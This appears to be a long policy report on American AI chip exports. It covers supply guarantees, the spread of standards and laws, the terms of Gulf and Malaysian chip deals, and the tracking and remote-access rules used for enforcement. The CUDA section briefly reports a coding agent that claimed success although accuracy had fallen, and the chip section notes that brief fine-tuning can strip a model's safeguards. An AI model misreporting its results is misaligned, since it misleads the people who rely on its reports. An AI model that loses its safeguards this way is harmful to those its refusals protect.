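IFP proposes giving foreign governments tools for evaluating American models, which would help them find out what they are buying. A health ministry could test whether a model gives safe advice in Swahili without relying on the developer's word. But testing a model doesn't guarantee that a country will keep access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Britain still lost access along with everyone else.

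Confidential computing, which IFP also recommends, should ease fears of American spying, but it wouldn't have helped in June, when the model had stopped running.

Supply guarantees deal with that problem more directly. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that importing governments negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access ends. They also propose writing enforceable guarantees into American export packages. Hospitals, power companies and national cyber agencies in allied countries could then keep using a model even if Washington had to restrict it.

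Such exemptions would have been hard to apply in June because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality. Allies that want exemptions may therefore have to accept stricter identity checks. This trade could be a better way to spread know-your-customer rules than demanding them, since the buyer would get a more reliable supply in return.

The harder problem is making the promise believable, because Washington could cite national security to break an agreement and few buyers could do much about it. Unlike Kenya, the Netherlands has some protection because American chip companies need machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML.

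A copy of the model on the buyer's own machines would protect the buyer better than a promise. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing open-weight models locally, with enough chips to run them, and regularly testing the switch to those models. An American company could offer the same protection by leaving a copy of a closed model with an ally. But that would expose the model to theft, and the US government could no longer shut it off, so it would probably allow this only for older models or its closest allies.

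## Whether a country's rules follow its hardware

Supporters of wide sales and buyers who fear dependence both assume that American hardware brings American standards with it. The evidence is good for technical conventions, patchier for security requirements and very thin for laws.

### Nvidia's software and the cost of leaving it

A country that buys Nvidia chips usually adopts the CUDA platform too. People outside Nvidia then keep CUDA in use without much help from the company. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) examines llama.cpp, a free program for running AI models on one's own machine. The project's core team and other outside contributors do most of the work on its CUDA code, because so many users own Nvidia chips. By 2026, Nvidia's engineers had come to account for about half of the activity on the project's code for Vulkan, an alternative meant to work with any company's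 chips. At least one of their contributions supports a feature found only on Nvidia hardware.

Two of Nvidia's rivals, AMD of the United States and Moore Threads of China, have benefited from making their chips compatible with code written for Nvidia's CUDA. An American convention can therefore spread through chips that the United States didn't export. This compatibility also makes it easier for a buyer to switch from Nvidia without replacing its software.

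A buyer that wants to leave CUDA altogether has to adapt its code, and AI has made that much cheaper. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, had Anthropic's Claude Code move ten research projects from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs, which don't use CUDA. The projects stayed in PyTorch, so the agent mainly had to change the layer underneath. Eight passed the main test, which required the original paper's key claim to hold on the TPUs or, if the original code had already missed that claim on Nvidia chips, the two results to match. The agent cost $2 to $23 per project, and a person had to step in 2.4 times on average.

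Checking the results was harder. Of 70 attempts to run the moved code, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. In one case the agent reported success although the model's accuracy had dropped from 86.53 to 84.89 percent, below the baseline in the original paper. A completed training run on TPUs cost 0.47 to 3.6 times as much as on Nvidia chips.

These were also fairly easy projects, because each had an experiment small enough for a single 16-gigabyte chip and the researchers chose all ten from projects with no obvious obstacles to moving them. A health service with thousands of chips would face a much bigger job. And switching to TPUs only replaces one American supplier with another. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes moving code by hand to newer platforms, including Chinese ones, as expensive. It presents a model, trained on Moore Threads chips, that writes low-level code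 for both CUDA and Moore Threads' own platform. If such tools keep improving, many countries may keep using CUDA because it works well, but it will give Washington less leverage than the first-mover argument assumes.

### What operators apply abroad

A data center's security requirements depend more on the company that runs it than on the chips inside. Amazon, Microsoft and Google certify their data centers in many countries to ISO 27001, an international security standard. They also meet host countries' standards, such as C5 in Germany and MTCS in Singapore, because customers there ask for them. An American operator brings independently audited security practices, but the importing country or an international body wrote many of the rules.

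The US government can also act abroad through an operator without the host government's agreement, as it did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. But such an order does not change the host country's law.

A buyer that runs its own chips can avoid an operator's rules altogether. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run models on ordinary computers, where cloud companies can't monitor them. He expects access restrictions to push more users to do this unless they have a supervised alternative. An exporter that wants its security practices to spread therefore has a reason to offer a good cloud service, since refusing to supply chips won't spread them.

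### Chinese models on American chips

The model running on a chip can come from the exporter's main rival. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think model builds on Alibaba's Qwen, even though the Emirates had reportedly agreed to exclude Chinese technology to get American chips. Since American companies design most of the world's AI chips, most copies of Chinese models outside China almost certainly run on American hardware.

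*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open-weight language models, mainly on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing them. It sorts the models by where the developer has its headquarters, so its figures don't show where the users are. It also uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) measures visits from 135 countries to the websites of American and Chinese models. The table shows both sources, with website visits in the last row.

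| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open-weight models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% (1.15 billion) | 36% (723 million) |
| New adaptations of open-weight models | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Use of leading open-weight models through OpenRouter | January 2026 | 73% | Under 28% |
| Visits to AI model websites | August 2025 | At most 7% | About 93% |

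European models account for the other 8 percent of downloads. The last row is very different because most people use AI through a site such as ChatGPT, while people who download a model usually want to build something with it. The download figures are more relevant to exported chips, since people can use ChatGPT without owning AI chips.

But downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, account for about three-quarters of the downloads.

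Download totals also vary by source. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's figure of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in the six months to August 2026, an average of more than 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million in February. Either downloads rose very quickly or Alibaba includes more models and files. Chinese models clearly lead by this measure, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

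EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* gives Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share by users' location at the end of 2025: 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and about 43 percent in Russia. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) describes surging use of DeepSeek in Africa, helped by partnerships with companies such as Huawei. Use remained low in North America and Europe.

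People in several of DeepSeek's strongest markets have limited access to American services, which probably explains much of its share. But ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) also reports that in many places its popularity tracked whether it was the default chatbot on widely available Chinese phones. This is some evidence that hardware can bring a model with it. Phones can do this because their makers choose which apps to install, whereas data center chips come without a chatbot.

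### What a chip can and can't determine

An AI chip multiplies and adds numbers in the same way whether it is running Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and regardless of which country's law applies to the output.

Suppose Indonesia's education ministry installs Qwen on Nvidia chips for use in schools. If a student asks about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, the model may avoid the question, because Chinese developers have to follow Beijing's content rules. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that such restrictions haven't stopped foreigners from using Chinese models. The ministry decides which students can log in, whether to keep their conversations and what other filters to add. Indonesia's parliament decides whether schools may use AI at all, and Nvidia has no say in any of these decisions. The student might get a different answer if the ministry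 replaced Qwen with Llama on the same chips, but the answer would stay much the same if it kept Qwen and switched to Huawei chips.

Even the model's influence is limited once a user has a copy. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. The ministry could try to retrain Qwen to discuss Tiananmen, and someone else could remove its refusals to help with crimes. With a closed model in the cloud, the company that runs it controls such changes. Gomes favors having chip designers build in ways to check or limit what the hardware runs. That would give hardware a larger role, but someone would still have to choose the limits.

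The companies and governments that promote AI models know that the models can carry influence. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) see a need for more permissive licensing to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its technology. More American open-weight models would help American developers compete with Qwen, but users could modify them as freely as they can modify Qwen.

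### Surveillance exports and political norms

If technology spreads political norms, Chinese surveillance systems are a likely place to see it, because Chinese companies developed many of them for a government that uses them to control dissent. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) studied trade in facial recognition and related surveillance AI. They started with the sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report, searched company websites and news coverage, and had a person check each deal. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. Chinese companies made 250 of these deals and American companies made 215.

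To account for countries that buy a lot from China in general, Beraja and colleagues used trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, as a baseline. Relative to that trade, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such difference.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest rose sharply (by one standard deviation). The researchers found no matching rise in purchases from the United States, or in mature democracies' purchases from China.

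Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell further in those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. One of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers, but groups this small could easily differ that much by chance.

This may not show the spread of Chinese norms, because buyers choose suppliers who suit them. A ruler who plans to crush the opposition may buy cameras and also rig the next election, so the two would go together even if the cameras had no effect on the vote. Beraja and colleagues accept this and suggest that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a move toward tighter control.

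The figures for American exports support that reading. When autocracies and weak democracies bought surveillance AI from the United States during unrest, their elections got worse by a similar amount, although this estimate is less certain. If technology carried its maker's political norms, buyers of American systems should have had better elections, or at least a smaller decline.

Some American norms reached foreign customers through companies' decisions about whom to sell to. Of the 23 American companies in the data, three had announced limits on such exports. IBM ruled out selling to certain kinds of regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to all governments. A police force that Microsoft turned away could still look for another supplier.

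Research on Huawei's telecommunications equipment comes closer to separating the equipment's effect on government behavior from governments' reasons for choosing it. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese finance abroad, recorded 153 Huawei projects worth roughly $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Political scientists used countries without such projects to estimate how much online repression each recipient would have had without them, then compared the estimates with what happened. In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring exceeded these estimates by 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and arrests for online posts did so by about 10 percent of the gap. The projects had no clear effect in democracies.

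Autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get Huawei projects after controlling for population, income and earlier Chinese aid. This weakens the explanation that repressive governments seek out the equipment, though a government already planning a crackdown might still order it first. The measures of repression are also expert ratings rather than direct counts.

Gagliardone (2020) finds that greater Chinese financing of communications in Africa didn't increase authoritarianism or lead countries to adopt a "Chinese model" of the internet. This conclusion is about recipients in general, so the equipment could still make repression easier in the most autocratic ones. Costa Rica, a democracy, was among the largest recipients of Huawei projects. In 2020 its prosecutors raided the president's offices over a unit that had gathered citizens' confidential data.

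The people who come with the equipment may matter as much as the equipment. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. An AI chip has more general uses than a surveillance network and usually comes with fewer people, so its own effect on politics is probably smaller.

### How laws spread from Brussels and Beijing

The strongest claim about hardware is that buying American technology leads a country to adopt American-style AI law. In the Washington Examiner, Rose, the Snowflake executive who wrote that "architecture carries policy", gives the example of a health ministry whose American diagnostic tools come from vendors "answerable to U.S. law". The vendors are, but the ministry still answers to its own parliament. To support the claim, Rose would need an example of a country that bought American technology and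 then passed an American-style AI law it wouldn't otherwise have passed, and he doesn't give one.

The EU has had more success in spreading its laws, though it has very little compute to sell. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explains why in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A foreign company has to follow EU rules to sell to Europeans. If making separate versions of its product is expensive, it may follow those rules everywhere. It then has a reason to want its own government to adopt similar rules, so that local competitors face the same costs.

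Bradford says that whether a regulator's rules spread abroad depends on five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the ability to enforce its rules and a willingness to make them strict. The rules have to cover something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers. And following one global standard has to be cheaper for companies than following several.

AI only partly meets the last condition. Training a frontier model is expensive, and fines under European law can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide sales, so a developer has good reason to train a single model that satisfies that law. But the developer can turn off a chatbot feature for European users and leave it on in Brazil. EU rules on how companies train and document models should therefore spread more easily than EU rules on particular uses.

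Governments also copy European law directly. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk ones. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with a similar structure in December 2024. Lawmakers in both countries borrowed from Europe even though their countries rely heavily on American chips.

China's approach is closer to what American exporters have in mind. In *The Beijing Effect* (2021), Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz argue that China influences how other countries govern data partly through the networks and data centers its companies build. They also give weight to China's role in setting technical standards and to foreign governments' own wish for more control over data. A government that already wants to keep data within its borders may find both Chinese equipment and Chinese law appealing, so, as with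 surveillance cameras, it is hard to tell how much the infrastructure changed the government's mind.

### Which American rules could travel

China and the EU have binding AI rules that another country could copy. China's filing system requires a security assessment before a large model's public launch. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than 700 large models had gone through the system by the end of 2025. In August 2026 the EU gained powers to enforce the AI Act's duties for the most capable models.

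The United States has much less to offer, because it has no general AI law that it could ask Indonesia to adopt. As of December 2026, Congress hasn't passed a law that requires frontier developers to test their models or report accidents. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a government review of up to 30 days before a model's release, but companies take part voluntarily. Federal law covers some uses of AI, such as publishing sexual deepfakes without consent, and older consumer protection laws also apply to AI companies.

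Binding rules for frontier models come mostly from US states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report incidents. New York's takes effect in 2027, and Illinois lawmakers passed one in May 2026. California's law could spread in the way Bradford describes, because several leading developers are based there and may use the same safety procedures everywhere. That would depend on California's legal authority over the companies and wouldn't require chip exports.

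The federal government can also block access to a model, as it did with two of Anthropic's. A foreign parliament could copy the power to issue such orders, but one order about two models would give it little basis for judging which models are safe enough to release.

Washington has detailed security requirements for data centers, which BIS wrote for the AI Diffusion Framework. BIS can put similar terms in an export license without waiting for Congress.

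## What governments have agreed to in return for chips

Since 2024, several governments and companies that badly wanted advanced chips have accepted American terms to get them. Washington has so far asked mostly for security and investment, and hardly at all for AI laws.

### Microsoft and G42

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, used to buy equipment from Huawei and invest in Chinese companies, and members of Congress worried that American technology would reach China through it. In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Both companies also accepted an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" worked out with the American and Emirati governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as setting binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. The full text isn't public, so "responsible AI"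 could mean a ban on certain uses or just a list of principles. G42 also agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure.

Press reports added that G42 had to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The company had begun doing so before the announcement. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides, and by February 2024 its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. This is the clearest case of a buyer changing its conduct to get American technology, but the change was mainly in hardware and investments. Graylin and Rosenwasser noted that the Emirates' K2-Think model still builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

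The first chips went to Microsoft's own data centers in the Emirates. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips under licenses from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more. Those amounts are equivalent to about 6,800 and 19,000 of Nvidia's newer H100s.

### The United Arab Emirates

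During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a much larger bargain, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. G42 and American companies would build a campus with five gigawatts of data centers, starting with one gigawatt. The governments didn't announce how many chips the deal would include, but MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* cites press reports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Reuters reported that about a fifth of them would go to G42.

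The U.S. Department of Commerce's official summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. The campus has to meet "robust US security standards", and the two governments will make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. The summary's closest reference to AI safety is the phrase "other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure".

The White House also announced, in a statement quoted by MEED, that the Emirates would build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as their own, and would bring their national security regulations closer to those of the United States. According to TechAfrica News (2025), the governments would strengthen know-your-customer checks and reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

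Delivery was slow. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of the annual number Reuters had reported for G42. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed the arrival of a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit.

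The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then eased export controls on the Emirates, moving them in July 2026 into Country Group A:5, a category for close partners that can receive many military and dual-use goods without individual licenses. For AI chips, the easier access applies only to entities that BIS approves, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the country's status as a major defense partner and its support for American national security, including the military campaign against Iran. Morgan Lewis also cites the Emirates' commitments to protect sensitive American technology. None of these reasons concerns how the Emirates regulate AI.

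G42 is also testing a tracking system meant to show American officials who uses its chips. Jacob Helberg of the State Department called the system voluntary. The UAE Embassy writes of "aligning regulatory standards" with the United States but doesn't name any Emirati law that has changed.

### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi government launched Humain, a state-owned AI company, in May 2025, just before Trump arrived in Riyadh. Nvidia said it would sell Humain several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. In November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, the US and Saudi governments signed a Strategic AI Partnership. That month the US Commerce Department gave Humain the same authorization as G42, for up to 35,000 GB300 chips on similar conditions. During the visit, the crown prince also raised the kingdom's investment pledge from $600 billion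 to almost $1 trillion.

By the end of August 2026, Humain was serving customers with AMD chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced plans with Nvidia to add up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer.

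It is hard to tell whether the agreement changed Saudi conduct, because Humain had no record before the deals. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, Amazon's cloud division, Qualcomm, AMD, Cisco and Microsoft among Humain's partners, but a new company might have chosen them without any agreement between governments. Both Gulf programs also depend heavily on Nvidia, and Hancock (2026) warned in November, in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, that turmoil at the company could complicate them.

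### Malaysia

The United States offered Malaysia tariff relief rather than chips, most of which Malaysian buyers could already get without a US license. The two countries signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, whose text is public, in October 2025. In it, Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. It also promised investment in the United States and large purchases of American goods, including semiconductors and data center equipment, and agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies.

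The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) reported that the agreement was still unratified in June 2026. In late November, Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reported that tariff talks would continue into the first quarter of 2027. The promise on export controls therefore probably isn't binding yet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed November's license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. It exempts chips going to US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower export status.

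Malaysia responded within days, investigating alleged re-exports and planning to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It had begun requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, three months before it signed the trade agreement. Pressure over smuggling therefore explains the change in Malaysia's conduct better than the agreement does.

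On December 1 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but nothing that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said the American condition required American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. November's license requirement covers chips going into Malaysia, so he may have been describing a separate demand from the trade talks.

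### Pax Silica

Joining Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, doesn't entitle a country to any particular number of chips. The State Department started it in December 2025 with seven signatories, including the United States. By August 2026 it had 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is public and contains few firm commitments. Members support closer cooperation on investment, minerals, energy, semiconductors and data centers. They recognize the importance of helping one another enforce rules that protect sensitive technology, and of opposing "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices". China is the obvious target, though the text does not name it. Members also "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but the declaration sets no quantities or dates.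 Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused.

In June 2026, 35 countries signed a second document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". It includes no duty to test models, report accidents or protect users. Helberg said at the signing event that governments shouldn't approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). This approach is the American legal model that Trump's export order describes, but signing requires very little of a government. The European Union signed the Pax Silica Declaration the same day and kept its AI Act.

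Some members have since gone a little further on security. On November 15, 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes the declaration as a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive, and says it proposes five working groups. This understanding could eventually make it easier for members to adopt matching export controls.

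The UAE has proposed that Pax Silica adopt a system for checking where American AI chips are and who uses them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). If other members agreed, a security practice from one deal would spread to countries outside it.

### Qatar

Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration eight days before its chip deal. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. If each chip uses as much power as those in Humain's October plan, together they will need about 930 megawatts, nearly as much as the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus.

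The terms cover physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. Commerce has published a press release but not the agreement, and it gave no date for the first shipment.

The limit is on the number of chips, not their total computing power. With 100,000 GB200s, QAI would have about as many as OpenAI's Abilene site was running in December 2025. If QAI bought newer, faster chips, it could stay within its limit and still pass the danger point that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set for Saudi or Emirati companies.

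The Commerce Department presents the deal as a successor to a May 2025 agreement on an economic partnership "worth at least $1.2 trillion". That is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output, so the figure must cover many years and probably includes much more than Qatari investment in the United States.

### Security, money and AI rules

The table sorts the buyers' known promises in the five bargains. It leaves out Pax Silica, which isn't a deal for chips or tariffs, and Microsoft's investment in G42, which benefited the buyer.

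| Kind of term | What buyers promised | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI law, safety or rights | G42: responsible AI; data protection. UAE: responsible deployment of infrastructure | 3 |
| Keeping technology from China | G42: export controls; removal of Chinese equipment*. UAE: customer checks; closer national security rules. Malaysia: alignment with US export controls; stopping companies from undermining them. Qatar: customer checks | 7 |
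| Other security requirements | G42: cybersecurity. UAE: US security standards. Saudi Arabia: security; reporting. Qatar: physical access; remote access | 6 |
| Technical conventions | G42: use of Microsoft's cloud | 1 |
| Money | UAE: US data centers to match its own. Saudi Arabia: investment. Malaysia: purchases; investment. Qatar: economic partnership | 5 |
| Diplomatic concessions | None in the published terms | 0 |

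*Only press reports describe this as a term of the deal.

Thirteen of the 22 terms concern security or export controls. Only three concern AI safety or rights, and one of those is a vague phrase in a press release. These counts are approximate, because unpublished agreements may contain more terms and a customer check can serve several purposes. No buyer is known to have promised to pass an AI law, although the UAE and Malaysia promised to bring other rules closer to US rules.

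The UAE's support against Iran helped it get a better export status, and both the UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica. But none of the published terms made support against Iran or membership in Pax Silica a condition for getting chips.

### Did Washington ask for enough?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Abu Dhabi agreement extended "the world's leading American tech stack" to an important partner, according to The National (2025). The Emirati ambassador, Al Otaiba, also says on his embassy's website, "We are not hedging." G42's break with Huawei and the UAE's willingness to let American officials monitor its chips support their statements. Malaysia, by contrast, wants both American and Chinese investment.

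One criticism is that Washington got too little in return for the chips. The UAE had announced its $1.4 trillion investment plan in March 2025, two months before the chip agreement, and Gulf funds were already large investors in the United States. The UAE's promise to match its domestic data centers with ones in the United States is a more convincing gain, because it is tied to what the UAE builds at home. The security terms are also useful, but they mostly protect American technology from risks that the exports create.

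The United States still has leverage. It took a year to deliver the first chips under the Abu Dhabi agreement, authorized far fewer for G42 than early reports suggested, and still decides which Emirati companies may have them. It hasn't used this leverage to get AI laws, so the deals don't show whether Gulf governments would have refused to pass them. A duty to report serious AI incidents might have been fairly easy to get from the UAE, whose rulers can make law by decree.

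Critics also say the chips strengthen authoritarian governments. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE are monarchies whose rulers don't face competitive elections, and many of the chips are for companies that their governments own or influence. The published terms of the Gulf deals contain no ban on surveillance or censorship like the one in the AI Diffusion Framework, though individual licenses may. Limiting the number of chips does little to prevent this, because a government needs far fewer chips to monitor its citizens than to train a frontier model.

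## Whether conditions can be enforced after the sale

Most of the promises Washington has obtained in exchange for chips concern where the chips will be and who may use them. American officials can check a chip's location fairly well if they have enough staff or the right software. Finding out who is using it is harder, and when a foreign buyer runs its own chips, officials depend largely on the buyer's cooperation.

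### How many chips go astray

Some exported chips reach people who aren't allowed to have them under the license. According to Faisal, Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate relies on indirect evidence such as press reports of individual deals. If the chips were H100s, the middle estimate would amount to more than half the computing power that OpenAI's Abilene site had in December 2025, and the lowest to about 4 percent.

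The count of smuggled chips also depends on which sales were legal. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought advanced chips without licenses through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, after Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Framework in May 2025. In guidance a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that such sales had needed a license all along. An estimate of smuggling could easily miss these purchases, because the buyers had no reason to hide chips they believed they could legally own. The guidance also said that data center operators acting in good faith didn't have to stop using chips they already had, even if BIS thought the sale had needed a license.

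### Reports and inspections

The cheapest way to monitor exported chips is to require the buyer to report on them. According to CustomsMobile, US regulations as of August 2026 required some approved data center companies to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. That duty may have ended in November, when BIS repealed most of the 2025 framework. These reports give officials a record to compare with other evidence, but without such evidence officials have only the buyer's word.

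BIS can send an export control officer to count the chips in a building and compare their serial numbers with the license. But CNAS found that in 2025 a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects. If all were running, an officer who visited one a week would need more than two years to see each once, and these officers also check many other kinds of controlled goods. BIS may have hired more officers since, but it would need many more to make frequent visits.

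Even a thorough inspection shows only what was in the building that day. Inspectors can't tell who logs in over the network unless the operator also lets them see its customer records.

### Checking location from a distance

The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking advanced AI chips after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves.

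The signals are the most demanding option and the only one that could work without visits or trust in the buyer. In a typical design, a server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a round trip of time *t* means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 750 kilometers. It could be in a data center in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China.

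A slow reply proves much less, because network delays can make a nearby chip seem far away. The exporter would therefore need servers reasonably close to each data center. It would also have to be confident that nobody could copy the key from the chip.

The industry has disagreed, at least in public, about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has since acted as if some tracking is feasible. Faisal reports that on November 30 it announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips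 for US government audits. The requirement doesn't cover a ministry that buys chips for its own use, and software may be easier to tamper with than a check built into the chip.

The bill is close to passing. It is one of the three chip measures that congressional leaders want in the annual defense bill, a plan Beijing denounced in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last the plan needed. Congress had not yet voted on the final package as of December 4, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

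Location checks won't catch a customer who uses the chips remotely from another country. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the chips are still where the license requires them to be.

### Why renting was legal

For years, US export rules did not cover this kind of renting. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to them, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips didn't cross a border when a customer logged in, so in BIS's view nothing had been exported to that customer.

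This made sense when the main worry was a machine ending up in the wrong country. It became a large gap once Washington wanted to keep computing power itself from Chinese developers. A company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could train a model on them in Johor. The New York Times reported that another firm ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center there, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

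### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS announced a rule to narrow this gap on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. At the time, chip diversion was drawing worldwide attention and observers expected close congressional oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Lawmakers were looking into how Nvidia chips had reached China. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

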